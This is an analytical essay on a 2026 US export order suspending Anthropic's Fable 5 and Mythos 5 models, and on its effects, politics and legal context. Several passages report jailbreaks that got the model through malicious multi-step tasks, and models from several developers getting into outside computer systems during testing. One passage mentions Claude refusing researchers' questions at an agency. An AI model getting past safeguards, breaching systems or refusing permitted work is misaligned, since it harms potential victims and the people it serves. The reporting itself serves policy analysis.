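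The best public evidence for caution came from British testers, not from Amazon. The Stack's *Anthropic forced to switch off new models by abrupt export control* reports a post by Xander Davies, who leads such testing at the UK's AI Security Institute. On the day Fable 5 came out, he wrote that he and a colleague had taken a few hours to find a jailbreak that made the model give malicious answers to single questions. After two more days, the jailbreak sometimes got the model through several steps of a malicious task using software tools. Davies called this "substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak". Anthropic could still truthfully say that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, but his post suggests that someone might find one fairly soon.

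It is unclear whether his findings influenced the order. If they did, the order had a perverse effect, because it barred the British institute from using the model. Theo Bearman, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, pointed out that the British institute could not help Anthropic fix the weaknesses while the ban lasted.

Officials also had good reason not to rely on Anthropic's word. A company that loses sales when it withdraws a product is likely to see a flaw in that product as minor. Anthropic had even more at stake than usual. It had filed to go public only days earlier, and bankers thought the share sale could raise $30 billion to $60 billion, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026).

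The share sale also gave Anthropic a reason to be careful, since a serious attack using Fable 5 would have put off investors. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's safeguards, and it accepted that the filters would annoy customers. Once officials had issued the order, they had a reason to keep it in place, because lifting it quickly would have looked like admitting a mistake. When both sides have reasons to slant their accounts, an independent test is more useful than an order, but the June 12 letter did not ask for a test.

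### Would the fix have come anyway?

When the controls ended, Anthropic had a new filter against Amazon's technique, and supporters of the order can reasonably cite the filter as a result. Eighteen days earlier, the company had been arguing that the technique revealed nothing dangerous.

Even without export controls, Anthropic would no doubt have kept improving its filters. It says it updates them as it learns of new jailbreak techniques, and it has since started a programme through which researchers can submit jailbreaks of Fable 5 for review. But it had little reason to make this change quickly, because it thought the technique unlocked only routine defensive work and knew that a stricter filter would interrupt more customers who were doing nothing wrong. It might have fixed the problem later, or decided that the fix was not worth making.

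Government pressure probably led to an earlier fix, but it is less clear that the shutdown was necessary. No published account describes officials offering Anthropic a period such as ten days to build a better filter while the model stayed online with tighter settings. Anthropic might have refused that too, but it would have been much easier to accept than an immediate withdrawal.

The fix also seems to have removed little danger, if Anthropic is right that other models could find the same flaws. The government may have gained more from Anthropic's promises of early testing and prompt reports, but Anthropic says these build on nearly two years of joint testing before release and about ten weeks of work with the government on the approach in the 2 June order.

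### Four people and one rule

The letter sorted users by nationality, while officials were worried about misuse. Four imaginary users show how far apart these are:

- an American criminal in Ohio who wants help breaking into a bank;
- a security engineer at a German hospital who wants to repair the hospital's software;
- a Canadian engineer who works on Fable 5 at Anthropic in San Francisco, on a temporary visa;
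- a hacker for a hostile state who has opened an account with a stolen American identity.

| User | Did the letter bar this person's access? | What happened in practice? |
|---|---|---|
| American criminal | No | Lost Fable 5 because Anthropic shut everyone out |
| German hospital's defender | Yes | Lost Fable 5 |
| Canadian engineer at Anthropic | Yes, even for her own work | Had to stop using both models, though her American colleagues did not |
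| State hacker with a false identity | Yes, but Anthropic would have taken him for an American | Lost Fable 5 because Anthropic shut everyone out |

Under its terms, the letter barred two people who posed no evident threat and permitted one who did. It also barred the state hacker, the main target, but a nationality check would have been least likely to catch him, because intelligence services are good at obtaining false papers, which hospital engineers rarely have.

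The total shutdown stopped both attackers, but only because Anthropic could not reliably check nationality. If it could have checked every customer's passport, it would have kept serving Americans, which would have complied more precisely with the export controls but protected the public less. The criminal would have kept Fable 5, the state hacker would have kept it under his stolen name, and the German hospital would still have lost it.

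The R Street Institute makes a similar criticism. Users can hide their location with a virtual private network, which routes their traffic through another country, and the directive did not stop an American from passing the model's answers to a foreigner. But the institute goes too far when it argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint and that a cloud service has none. Anthropic's servers were an effective chokepoint for the model as a whole, although they gave the company no way to distinguish foreign users from Americans.

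Denying access matters more when prosecution is impossible, which is a sensible reason to treat foreign attackers differently. American police can arrest the man in Ohio but not a Russian officer in Moscow. This justifies looking hard for accounts linked to hostile states, but not barring the German engineer, whose own police would help.

A restriction based on nationality makes more sense for preventing copying than for preventing hacking. In *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), the French AI and Digital Council, which advises the French government, interprets the order partly as an attempt to keep Chinese developers from training their own models on Fable 5's answers. A developer's location matters for that purpose, but the Council says Fable 5 already throttled itself when it detected such attempts. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris concedes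 that the suspension inconvenienced the Chinese laboratories but says they carried on with GPT-5.5 and other models.

The American criminal could have done the same on the night of the shutdown. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Stamos said, as an example of Fable 5's limits, that users "cannot give Fable the entire Linux kernel", the core of a widely used operating system, and ask for every security bug. If he is right, and if Anthropic's comparison with other models is accurate, the order reduced the danger from Fable 5 only slightly.

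The export control may have done more good with Mythos 5 if a China-linked group really had gained access to the model, but closing one organisation's account would have achieved the same.

### What defenders lost

Stamos organised the open letter of 14 June, *On Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, which was addressed to Lutnick and Cairncross. It had nearly 150 signatures by 16 June and more than 170 by the end of that week. The signatories included Joe Levy, chief executive of the security company Sophos, and Paul Vixie, who helped build the internet's domain name system.

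The signatories complained that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" without a real risk to justify it. They argued that Mythos-class models were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. The Record's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s frontier cybersecurity AI models* quotes their warning that Chinese models anyone can download "are only months behind the best American models".

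These claims are in some tension. The better Fable 5 was than other models, the more both attackers and defenders lost when it went offline. The model's quality alone therefore can't show that the shutdown greatly harmed defenders but barely hindered attackers, and the signatories would need some other evidence for that.

Attackers can switch tools more easily than defenders. A criminal can open an account with another developer in minutes, or download a model and run it himself. A hospital may need approval from its lawyers and its data protection officer before it sends code to a new supplier. SC Media reported one complaint that company policy restricts defenders but not attackers. So the same loss of access probably hurt defenders more, though not by as much as the open letter implies.

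Nobody seems to have measured the damage from the suspension, and there are no published counts of flaws that went unrepaired because of it or of attacks that succeeded as a result. The evidence is testimony from people who work in security. It deserves some weight, but many of them also sell security services or use Anthropic's products.

The loss was probably greatest for organisations that had Mythos 5, because the alternatives were weaker. Foreign partners waited longer than the American institutions that regained it on 26 June. After the controls ended, The Record reported that access was still restricted to vetted US organisations. Anthropic had invited the European Union's cybersecurity agency to use Mythos, but on 1 July the European Commission said this had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude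 Mythos access* (2026).

While the controls were in force, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, was telling business leaders to prepare immediately for AI-assisted attacks, warning that "the timeline is not years, it is months." The alliance's American members were asking foreign companies to strengthen their defences while the Commerce Department kept one of the best defensive tools from them.

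Some of the harm has outlasted the controls. Moussouris points out that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos, so they have to use Fable 5 with its stricter filter. She also believes every American developer is now under pressure to make its filters too sensitive, for fear of receiving a letter of its own. Security experts similarly told Axios in *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) that developers might remove abilities defenders rely on.

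This is plausible, because Commerce never published a limit for developers to stay within. But Moussouris gives no example of another company tightening its filters for this reason. Her most striking example of oversensitivity, a question about flatulent bees, involved Fable 5's biological weapons filter, not its new hacking filter. Anthropic says it will refine the new filter to reduce false alarms, so this drawback may lessen.

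### Customers, foreign staff and people who report flaws

Losing a three-day-old model was probably an annoyance for most ordinary customers, though a few, such as Legion, said they had already built their work around it. The Stack assumed the suspension was costing Anthropic "huge sums" but gave no figure.

Spending data suggest that customers did not urgently need Fable 5 back. Ramp, which issues company credit cards, tracks AI spending by 70,000 businesses. In its July figures, relayed by Willison, the older Opus 4.8 accounted for 28% of spending on Anthropic's models, followed by Sonnet 4.6 at 8.3% and then Fable. Willison favours price as the explanation, which is simpler than fear of another suspension, though that fear may have kept some customers away. After 7 July, many subscribers also had to pay for Fable 5 with separate credits.

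Investors seem to have taken the affair calmly too. Jay Ritter, a University of Florida professor who studies share offerings, told DW that a prediction market gave an 85% chance that Anthropic would announce its offering before November. The figure had barely changed in the week after the order, because traders expected the government to lift the restrictions soon.

Anthropic's foreign employees were barred for two weeks from models that some of them had helped to build. The French AI and Digital Council saw "a major opportunity" for European, Canadian and Asian laboratories to recruit them, but acknowledged that France has few jobs at the forefront of AI outside a handful of companies such as Mistral and AMI Labs. There is no public sign that anyone left Anthropic over the order. Engineers on visas now know that a government order can suddenly bar them from their work, which may have a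 more lasting effect on where they choose to work next.

The order may also discourage people from reporting flaws. A researcher who reports a jailbreak normally expects the developer to fix it. If her report might instead lead the government to withdraw the product, she may keep quiet because she depends on the model or her employer is a customer. A company could also be tempted to exaggerate a flaw in a rival's product. Developers might share reports with fewer outsiders, especially since an official disparaged Moussouris after Anthropic asked for her opinion.

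This worry is reasonable, but no figures yet show that reports of jailbreaks have fallen, and Anthropic's new reporting programme encourages people to submit them. Amazon's researchers also got a faster response than most people who report a flaw, which could encourage others to report flaws when they think a developer is ignoring them.

### What allies objected to

The order reached foreign governments just before the G7 summit opened in Évian, France, on 15 June. President Emmanuel Macron hosted, and Amodei and other AI executives joined the leaders for lunch on 17 June.

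Macron called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised that the most advanced models could be dangerous, but criticised the response as "strictly nationalist", according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). He also warned, DW reported, that France would not buy American models if "you can just flip the switch" overnight.

At the closing press conference, Macron (2026) agreed that governments must keep these models away from authoritarian regimes and people who threaten cybersecurity, but said "the answer cannot be a lack of cooperation between democracies". He wanted democracies to set common standards and share what they learned about security risks, and said ministers would meet in September to finalise the plan. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that he also discussed supplying the models abroad through "trusted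 partners". Commerce adopted that idea nine days later, but only for American institutions.

The European Commission took a similar view. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier acknowledged that the new models raised serious security concerns, but said emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). He also said the affair showed why Europe needed to strengthen its "technological sovereignty", meaning its ability to manage without foreign suppliers (Foo and Bayer, 2026, *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*).

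The United States refused Britain's request for an exemption, according to DW. The refusal was hard to defend on security grounds because Britain shares intelligence with the United States and had helped test Fable 5's safeguards. Tom Tugendhat, a Conservative member of parliament, concluded that Britain could not carry on as it was "and remain sovereign". India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for "broad and inclusive" access to American models.

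These governments objected to being treated like adversaries and to learning about the order from the news. None of them said that dangerous models should be available to everyone. An order that exempted close allies would have addressed most of the complaint and fitted the military-intelligence rule better.

It is harder to say whether the anger will lead to action. Macron promised more money for French AI, but the Commission had announced its package to strengthen European computing before the order. Clemens Fuest, president of the ifo Institute, a German economic research body, estimates that Europe controls less than 5% of the world's AI infrastructure, compared with 75% for the United States and 15% for China. The Decoder found that European experts agreed the order was a wake-up call but disagreed about what to do next.

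Keeping data in Europe would not solve the problem. The French AI and Digital Council points out that an American service running in a French data centre can still be switched off from the United States. Developing a European model would help, but many national AI projects adapt American or Chinese models. The National Law Review reports, for example, that Singapore's best-known model and one from the United Arab Emirates are built on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

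### Did the order push buyers towards Chinese models?

Many leading Chinese models are "open-weight", meaning anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own computers. Neither Washington nor the developer can then switch it off. Critics of the order predicted that foreign buyers would now value that protection more. Neil Shah, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, called the ban "a great move for China", according to Fortune (2026), and the R Street Institute thought it was an effective advertisement for alternatives to American AI.

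The alternatives were good enough to tempt some buyers. Z.ai, a Chinese developer also known as Zhipu, released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 in mid-June, and CAISI judged it comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 overtook Fable 5 on a major coding leaderboard. The South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* (2026) reported that the suspension had raised concerns about the reliability of American AI.

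Evidence of a shift in use is much weaker. It comes mostly from OpenRouter, a service through which software developers send requests to hundreds of models. OpenRouter counts tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Gülen (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter* that Chinese models already accounted for 61% of tokens in February, almost four months before the order. In the week before Lutnick's letter, the four most-used models on the service all came from Chinese companies.

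The order therefore could not have given Chinese models their lead. The National Law Review puts their share in mid-2026 at also roughly 61%. That might mean the order made no difference, but the figure is so close to February's that it may be the same one repeated.

Some traffic data from the suspension suggest that GLM's usage rose while Anthropic's share fell. But GLM-5.2 came out at almost the same time as the order, which makes the cause hard to identify. Developers usually try a strong new model, particularly a cheap one, and would have done so even if Fable 5 had stayed online. Others may have used GLM as a stopgap and switched back in July.

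A better test would compare customers in different countries. If buyers were leaving because they feared the United States could cut off their access, foreign customers should have left at higher rates than American ones, and they should have left OpenAI and Google as well as Anthropic. No such comparison seems to have been published.

OpenRouter's token counts also make the business at stake look larger than it is. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic handled only about 12% of the service's tokens but took roughly half of customers' spending. Developers send large volumes of simple work to cheap models and pay more for difficult work, so a Chinese model can handle most of the tokens while Anthropic keeps the most profitable customers. OpenRouter's users are also unusual in choosing a service that makes switching easy. A bank with a yearly contract would take much longer to leave,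 so its reaction might not appear in any data for a year or more.

Chinese models carry their own risks, which should slow any rush towards them. The National Law Review warns that a company subject to American export law can break it by how it works with a Chinese model. Some governments and businesses will also distrust a model trained under Chinese censorship, even if it runs on their own machines. American and French open-weight models can be downloaded too, so one of them would give a buyer the same protection from a shutdown if it were good enough.

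A cautious foreign buyer would most likely keep using American models for difficult work and have a downloaded model ready as a backup. The German hospital could do this without moving any routine tasks away from Claude. This would cost American companies little at first, but it would make it much easier for buyers to leave the next time the US government cut off a model, or when their contracts came up for renewal.

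## Was the decision political or arbitrary, and how could one tell?

People who called the June 12 letter political could mean that the government was punishing a critic, that it was helping Anthropic's rivals, or that it acted without consistent standards, whatever its motives. The public evidence is strongest for the charge of arbitrariness. Retaliation is possible but unproven, and little evidence supports favouritism.

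| Charge | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliation | The officials responsible cited the company's criticism or lawsuits, or gave reasons that their own behaviour contradicted | They wanted the same controls for other reasons, or asked only for changes that addressed the danger |
| Favouritism | They spared a rival whose model was as dangerous and whose safeguards had failed in the same way | They put similar pressure on rivals, or the order hurt the company that supposedly wanted it |
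| Arbitrariness | They had no clear standard, skipped ordinary checks or ignored milder options | They wrote down beforehand what the danger was and why milder measures would not work |

Arbitrariness is the easiest to establish because it does not require proof of what anyone was thinking.

### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

The suspicion of retaliation comes mainly from a dispute earlier in the year, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes. American defence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that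 existing law did not account for what AI could do with surveillance data.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said he would otherwise designate the company a "supply-chain risk", which would exclude it from defence work. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

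The next afternoon, President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal". He announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with Anthropic, even those unrelated to defence.

The Pentagon produced its reasons one business day after Hegseth's announcement, in a four-page memo dated 2 March by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was also negotiating the contract. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic on 3 March under two statutes, and the company challenged each designation in a separate court.

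### How the California court found retaliation

To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, a company must show that it did something the Constitution protects, such as criticising the government. It must also show that the government's response would discourage a person of ordinary firmness from continuing, and that the protected activity was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have acted the same way anyway, not merely that it could have.

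The California court blocked the Pentagon's actions with a preliminary injunction on 26 March, calling them "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". On 27 August it ruled for Anthropic on most of the company's claims. Some of the court's evidence came from the government's own words, including a memo in which Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

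Officials' behaviour also contradicted their stated fear of sabotage. Hegseth had considered using the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei to say they were "very close" to a deal. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos.

The government also changed its explanation during the case. Michael first claimed that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during a military operation. After Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, the government argued that the company might tamper with a future version. The California court found the designation arbitrary as well as retaliatory. It also found that the Pentagon had misunderstood the technology, and that Anthropic could easily have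 corrected the misunderstanding if officials had consulted it first.

### How the Washington court reached the opposite result

The D.C. Circuit heard the challenge under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case was pending, weighing what it called the "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against military needs during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

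The two courts could reach different results partly because the statutes differ. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person". The Washington majority therefore did not need to find that Anthropic meant harm. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the dissenting judge thought the Washington statute also required malicious intent.

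The courts also disagreed about motive. The D.C. Circuit found that Anthropic's public advocacy played no part in the designation, which it attributed to the company's refusal of a contract term. It deferred more to the Pentagon than the California court did, asking only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable, and relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The California court gave little weight to what appears to be the same episode, because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

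The Pentagon has a reasonable argument. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed a brief supporting the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier who can withhold or alter vital technology creates a risk even without intending sabotage. A commander cannot safely depend on a model that might refuse an order. That is a reason to buy from another supplier, which the California court accepted the Pentagon was free to do. It is a much weaker reason to stop a contractor from using Claude for work unrelated to the military.

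The disagreement is partly about whether refusing to do something counts as speech. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) argues that punishing a company for refusing to take part in something is not automatically retaliation for speech, but it treats the insults from Trump and Hegseth as close to admissions that Anthropic's opinions, and not only its refusal, had annoyed them.

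The Washington case was still pending in November. Law360 reported that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear it, arguing that the ruling exposed American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former officials supported the request. They argued that reaching the conclusion first and justifying it later is "the hallmark of pretext".

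The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably take the case, because the circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). For now, a permanent injunction blocks one designation and the other remains in force (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*).

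### Did the June order punish a critic?

No court has ruled on whether the June 12 letter was retaliation, but the California test is a useful way to assess it. Anthropic was suing the Pentagon at the time, which the First Amendment protects, and Amodei had often criticised the government's plans for AI. Losing their newest models would discourage most companies from suing or criticising the government. It is harder to show that the lawsuit or the criticism was a substantial reason for the letter.

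The most quoted evidence is Hegseth's remark after the order that events kept confirming the Pentagon's decision to throw Anthropic "out of our building—forever", as reported by Rozenshtein. The remark shows that Hegseth was pleased and thought it vindicated him, but not that he had any part in the order, which Lutnick signed on behalf of a different department.

David Sacks said instead that officials acted reluctantly after Anthropic refused to fix or withdraw the model. He also praised the company's technical abilities, which is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's tone. But Sacks was defending the decision, so his account cannot settle the matter either.

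A recent appeals case suggests how a judge might treat Hegseth's remark. Federal unions had challenged an executive order as retaliation, citing hostile comments in the accompanying talking points. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, ruled that the comments weren't enough because the order had a legitimate basis in national security and contained no retaliatory language. The California court thought Anthropic's case was different because Trump and Hegseth had put their hostility into the directives themselves. Lutnick's letter contained no comparable insults, so it looks more like the order in the unions' case. But it gave few facts about the danger, which would make its security basis harder to defend.

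Officials gave four reasons for the letter: military intelligence, the jailbreak, suspected Chinese access and Anthropic's attitude. Changing explanations helped persuade the California court that the Pentagon's reasons were a pretext, but they are weaker evidence here. Different officials gave the reasons for the letter, some anonymously, whereas the Pentagon changed its position in court after Anthropic had rebutted its earlier one. All four reasons could also have been true at once.

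Officials who were angry that Anthropic kept Fable 5 online were reacting to a business decision, which the First Amendment does not protect the way it protects criticism. Their complaint about the company's "lack of seriousness" is harder to classify, because a government can reasonably consider how a company responds to a warning, but it is not misconduct for a company to disagree with officials about the severity of a flaw.

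Several facts suggest that security was a real motive. The letter covered only two models, and officials left the rest of Anthropic's business alone, including Opus 4.8. The NSA was reportedly pushing for emergency export controls before Amazon found the jailbreak, apparently because of what Mythos could do. But the NSA is part of the Pentagon and answers to Hegseth, which makes its push weaker evidence of a security motive.

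Lawyers writing in Mondaq see a consistent policy behind the two disputes, in which the government wants unrestricted use of AI for itself while limiting what foreigners can use. In February the Pentagon punished Anthropic for restricting its model too much, and in June Commerce acted because the company's safeguards seemed too weak. Together these actions might seem to show a government determined to find fault with Anthropic, but one can object to the policy without believing that it was a vendetta.

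### What the quick settlement says about motive

The controls lasted 18 days, which is some evidence that officials did not mainly want to hurt Anthropic. The Pentagon, by contrast, was still defending its designation more than eight months after announcing it. None of the commitments recorded in Lutnick's last letter required Anthropic to drop its lawsuit or stop criticising the administration, and Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon in court that autumn.

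This is good evidence of a security motive, but a government can punish a company and then reach an agreement with it. The Pentagon argued in court that it would not have kept negotiating if it had been retaliating for speech. The California court rejected this argument, finding it plausible that officials would have "quietly made a deal" after making a public example of Anthropic. An 18-day shutdown could also serve to make a public example of a company.

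The talks reportedly also became easier when Tom Brown took over from Amodei. This might be because officials' dislike of Amodei had made the dispute worse, or equally because a new negotiator could make concessions without seeming to back down. The change is therefore only weak evidence of why officials sent the letter.

The most useful evidence would show whether Commerce would have sent the same letter to a developer it liked.

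### How officials treated other developers

Officials answered the charge of unequal treatment by saying that no other model had reached the level of Mythos. One told Axios that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration so that the government could prepare its own defences. If officials apply that rule to every developer, Anthropic received the first letter only because its model reached that level before any other.

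Anthropic's own claims support part of this account. The company called Mythos 5 the best model at hacking. Its tests showed that other models could match Amazon's results, but didn't show that those models were as dangerous as Mythos 5. Officials could therefore treat Anthropic differently from OpenAI without favouring OpenAI.

But nobody outside the government can check what the threshold is, and officials had probably not finished developing their classified measure of hacking ability when they acted. Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable hacking abilities, which assumes that such models already existed. If officials define the threshold by one company's product, they can too easily say that no other company has reached it.

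The best available comparison is with OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6. According to Mondaq, the administration asked the company to release it in stages, starting with a small group of approved organisations, while officials looked into security concerns. This weakens the charge of favouritism, because officials were also putting pressure on Anthropic's main rival.

A request before release is much gentler than an order three days after it. But before sending the letter, officials also asked Anthropic to withdraw its models, and it declined. To know whether officials treated the companies equally, one would need to know what they would have done if OpenAI had declined too.

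The mid-2026 incidents in which OpenAI, Google and Meta models got into outside computer systems are hard to use as another test, because Commerce does not normally publish its export letters. Nvidia disclosed its letter to investors, but a company that does not expect a large financial effect may say nothing. The lack of a public announcement would therefore not prove that Commerce sent the other developers no letters.

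Those incidents are also imperfect comparisons. In June officials feared that a user could get Fable 5 to help with an attack. A model that gets into a system while its own developer is running it has a different fault, which barring foreign customers would not correct. An order to stop the tests or isolate the model better would make more sense. If Commerce sent no export letter in such a case, it may have recognised that a letter would not help.

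A fair comparison would need another developer whose model was as capable as Mythos and had a known way around its safeguards, and who refused to take the model offline. If Commerce took no action against that developer, the charge of favouritism would be much stronger.

### Amazon's mixed interests

Amazon's part in the affair attracted suspicion because the company is both a partner and a competitor of Anthropic. It is a major investor, supplies computing power and sells access to Claude through its cloud service, but it also develops AI models that compete with Claude.

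As a competitor, Amazon might have gained if customers had lost confidence in Anthropic and switched to Amazon's models. As an investor, it stood to lose from a public ban, particularly just before Anthropic's planned share sale. It also stood to lose business as a supplier whenever customers used Anthropic's models less. Amazon probably stood to lose more from the order than it could expect to gain.

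Amazon also had ordinary reasons to speak up. It runs computer systems for many companies and public bodies, and attackers might have used Fable 5 to target them. If Amazon had kept quiet and an attack had followed, its silence would have looked like an attempt to protect its investment in Anthropic. Jassy also reportedly told Bessent that he was worried about every developer's most advanced models, which suggests he did not want officials to single out Anthropic.

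The identities of the other companies that called officials may matter more. Axios counted at least five but did not name them. Calls from banks or power companies would suggest real alarm about hacking, while calls from Anthropic's direct rivals would make favouritism more plausible, especially if those rivals had similar models.

A rival who reports a dangerous flaw might profit from it and still be right, so officials should not ignore the report, but they should test the claim themselves before acting on it. The published accounts describe companies raising concerns, not officials setting out to help one of them, so the charge of favouritism remains mostly a suspicion.

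### What Kessler told Congress

BIS head Jeffrey Kessler faced questions about the letter at a House Foreign Affairs Committee budget hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model."

When Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that this was the job of CAISI, another part of Commerce. He added that the government independently assesses frontier models. His answer was too general to show whether CAISI had tested Amazon's technique before Lutnick signed the letter. Anthropic later reported that CAISI's researchers considered even the original safeguards "extraordinarily strong". CAISI may have been more worried on 12 June and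 changed its mind after further tests, but Commerce would need to confirm that.

Kessler also said that an is-informed letter does not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications. An application from Anthropic for a licence to serve one hospital in Canada could therefore have received more outside scrutiny than the order that barred the hospital. That makes the decision look more arbitrary. It also slightly weakens the case that the decision was retaliation, since Hegseth's department had no formal say, though it could still have influenced the decision informally through the NSA.

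Urgency is a fair reason to skip a review that takes weeks, but a less convincing reason to skip review altogether. Officials spent hours that Friday talking to Anthropic and could have consulted three departments in that time.

In June, four House members from both parties sent Lutnick questions about testing, comparable models and Anthropic's chance to respond. The questions closely resemble the ordinary legal test for an arbitrary decision. Under that test, a decision is arbitrary if the agency relied on factors Congress did not want it to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence. ECRA prevents courts from applying this test to most export decisions, but Congress and the public can still sensibly use it to judge them.

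The letter does badly by that standard. Officials published no test results. They also seem to have given little thought to milder options, although ECRA calls for using export controls only as far as necessary. Two weeks later Commerce let more than 100 named institutions use Mythos 5. It could have considered the same exemption on 12 June, because Anthropic already knew which organisations had the model.

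Representative Ami Bera, another Democrat, praised Anthropic's cooperation and asked Kessler how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" for restricting the models of any developer that avoided the testing arrangement in the June executive order. That arrangement is officially voluntary, but a threat of export controls makes it much harder to decline. One person familiar with the matter had already told Axios that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime".

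The threat was apparently meant for every developer, so it doesn't suggest a grudge against Anthropic. But it fits the facts of June poorly, because Anthropic received the first letter even though it had cooperated, at least in part, before release. According to Mondaq, the company had given the government a preview of Fable 5 and worked with it to reduce the risks. Other developers therefore cannot tell how well cooperating would protect them.

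Members of both parties were uneasy about how BIS works. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply equally to all. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler answered that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security."

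He may be right, but a published standard would also protect officials from charges of bias, because they could cite it when they treated two companies differently. Just Security suggested in June that Commerce could end the speculation about its motives by explaining the threat, what a developer must do to remove it, and whether other models might face the same restrictions. Commerce could do this without revealing how the jailbreak worked or what the NSA knows about foreign hackers.

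## What has changed since, and what would a better rule look like?

President Trump's executive order of 2 June was meant to let officials examine advanced models without forcing developers to hand them over. Officials have since finished the testing arrangement the order called for but kept its contents secret. Six companies have made voluntary safety promises, and Congress has not passed a law on when the government may stop a model.

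### The June 2 order

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order published in the Federal Register, directed agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers, alongside the classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days.

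Those 30 days come before the developer shares the model with other "trusted partners", such as companies that protect critical infrastructure. The order does not limit how long these partners can have the model to themselves, so the public may wait longer than 30 days. Some people in the industry had wanted the government to have only 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026).

The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together, but the order gives no criteria for choosing them, as Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* points out. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that this could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

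The order doesn't penalize a developer that stays out of the framework, and it gives nobody a right to sue. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, and BGR says a May draft didn't include even that.

The classified test would probably not have settled the dispute over Fable 5. It measures what a model can do, whereas the two sides disagreed about whether the safeguards worked. Early access could give officials time to test safeguards too, but the order does not require them to.

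### What an export threat does to a voluntary scheme

On 26 June, the day Commerce let selected institutions use Mythos 5 again, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of customers. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company had shown the models to the government beforehand and was limiting the release at the government's request. OpenAI had told officials who the customers were.

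Press reports describe closer control. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the government was approving each customer's access, and called this the first American release of a frontier model under a government-managed access list. TechSpot, citing The Information, reported that the request followed concerns at two White House offices and that officials wanted intelligence agencies to look for threats before hostile governments could use the models.

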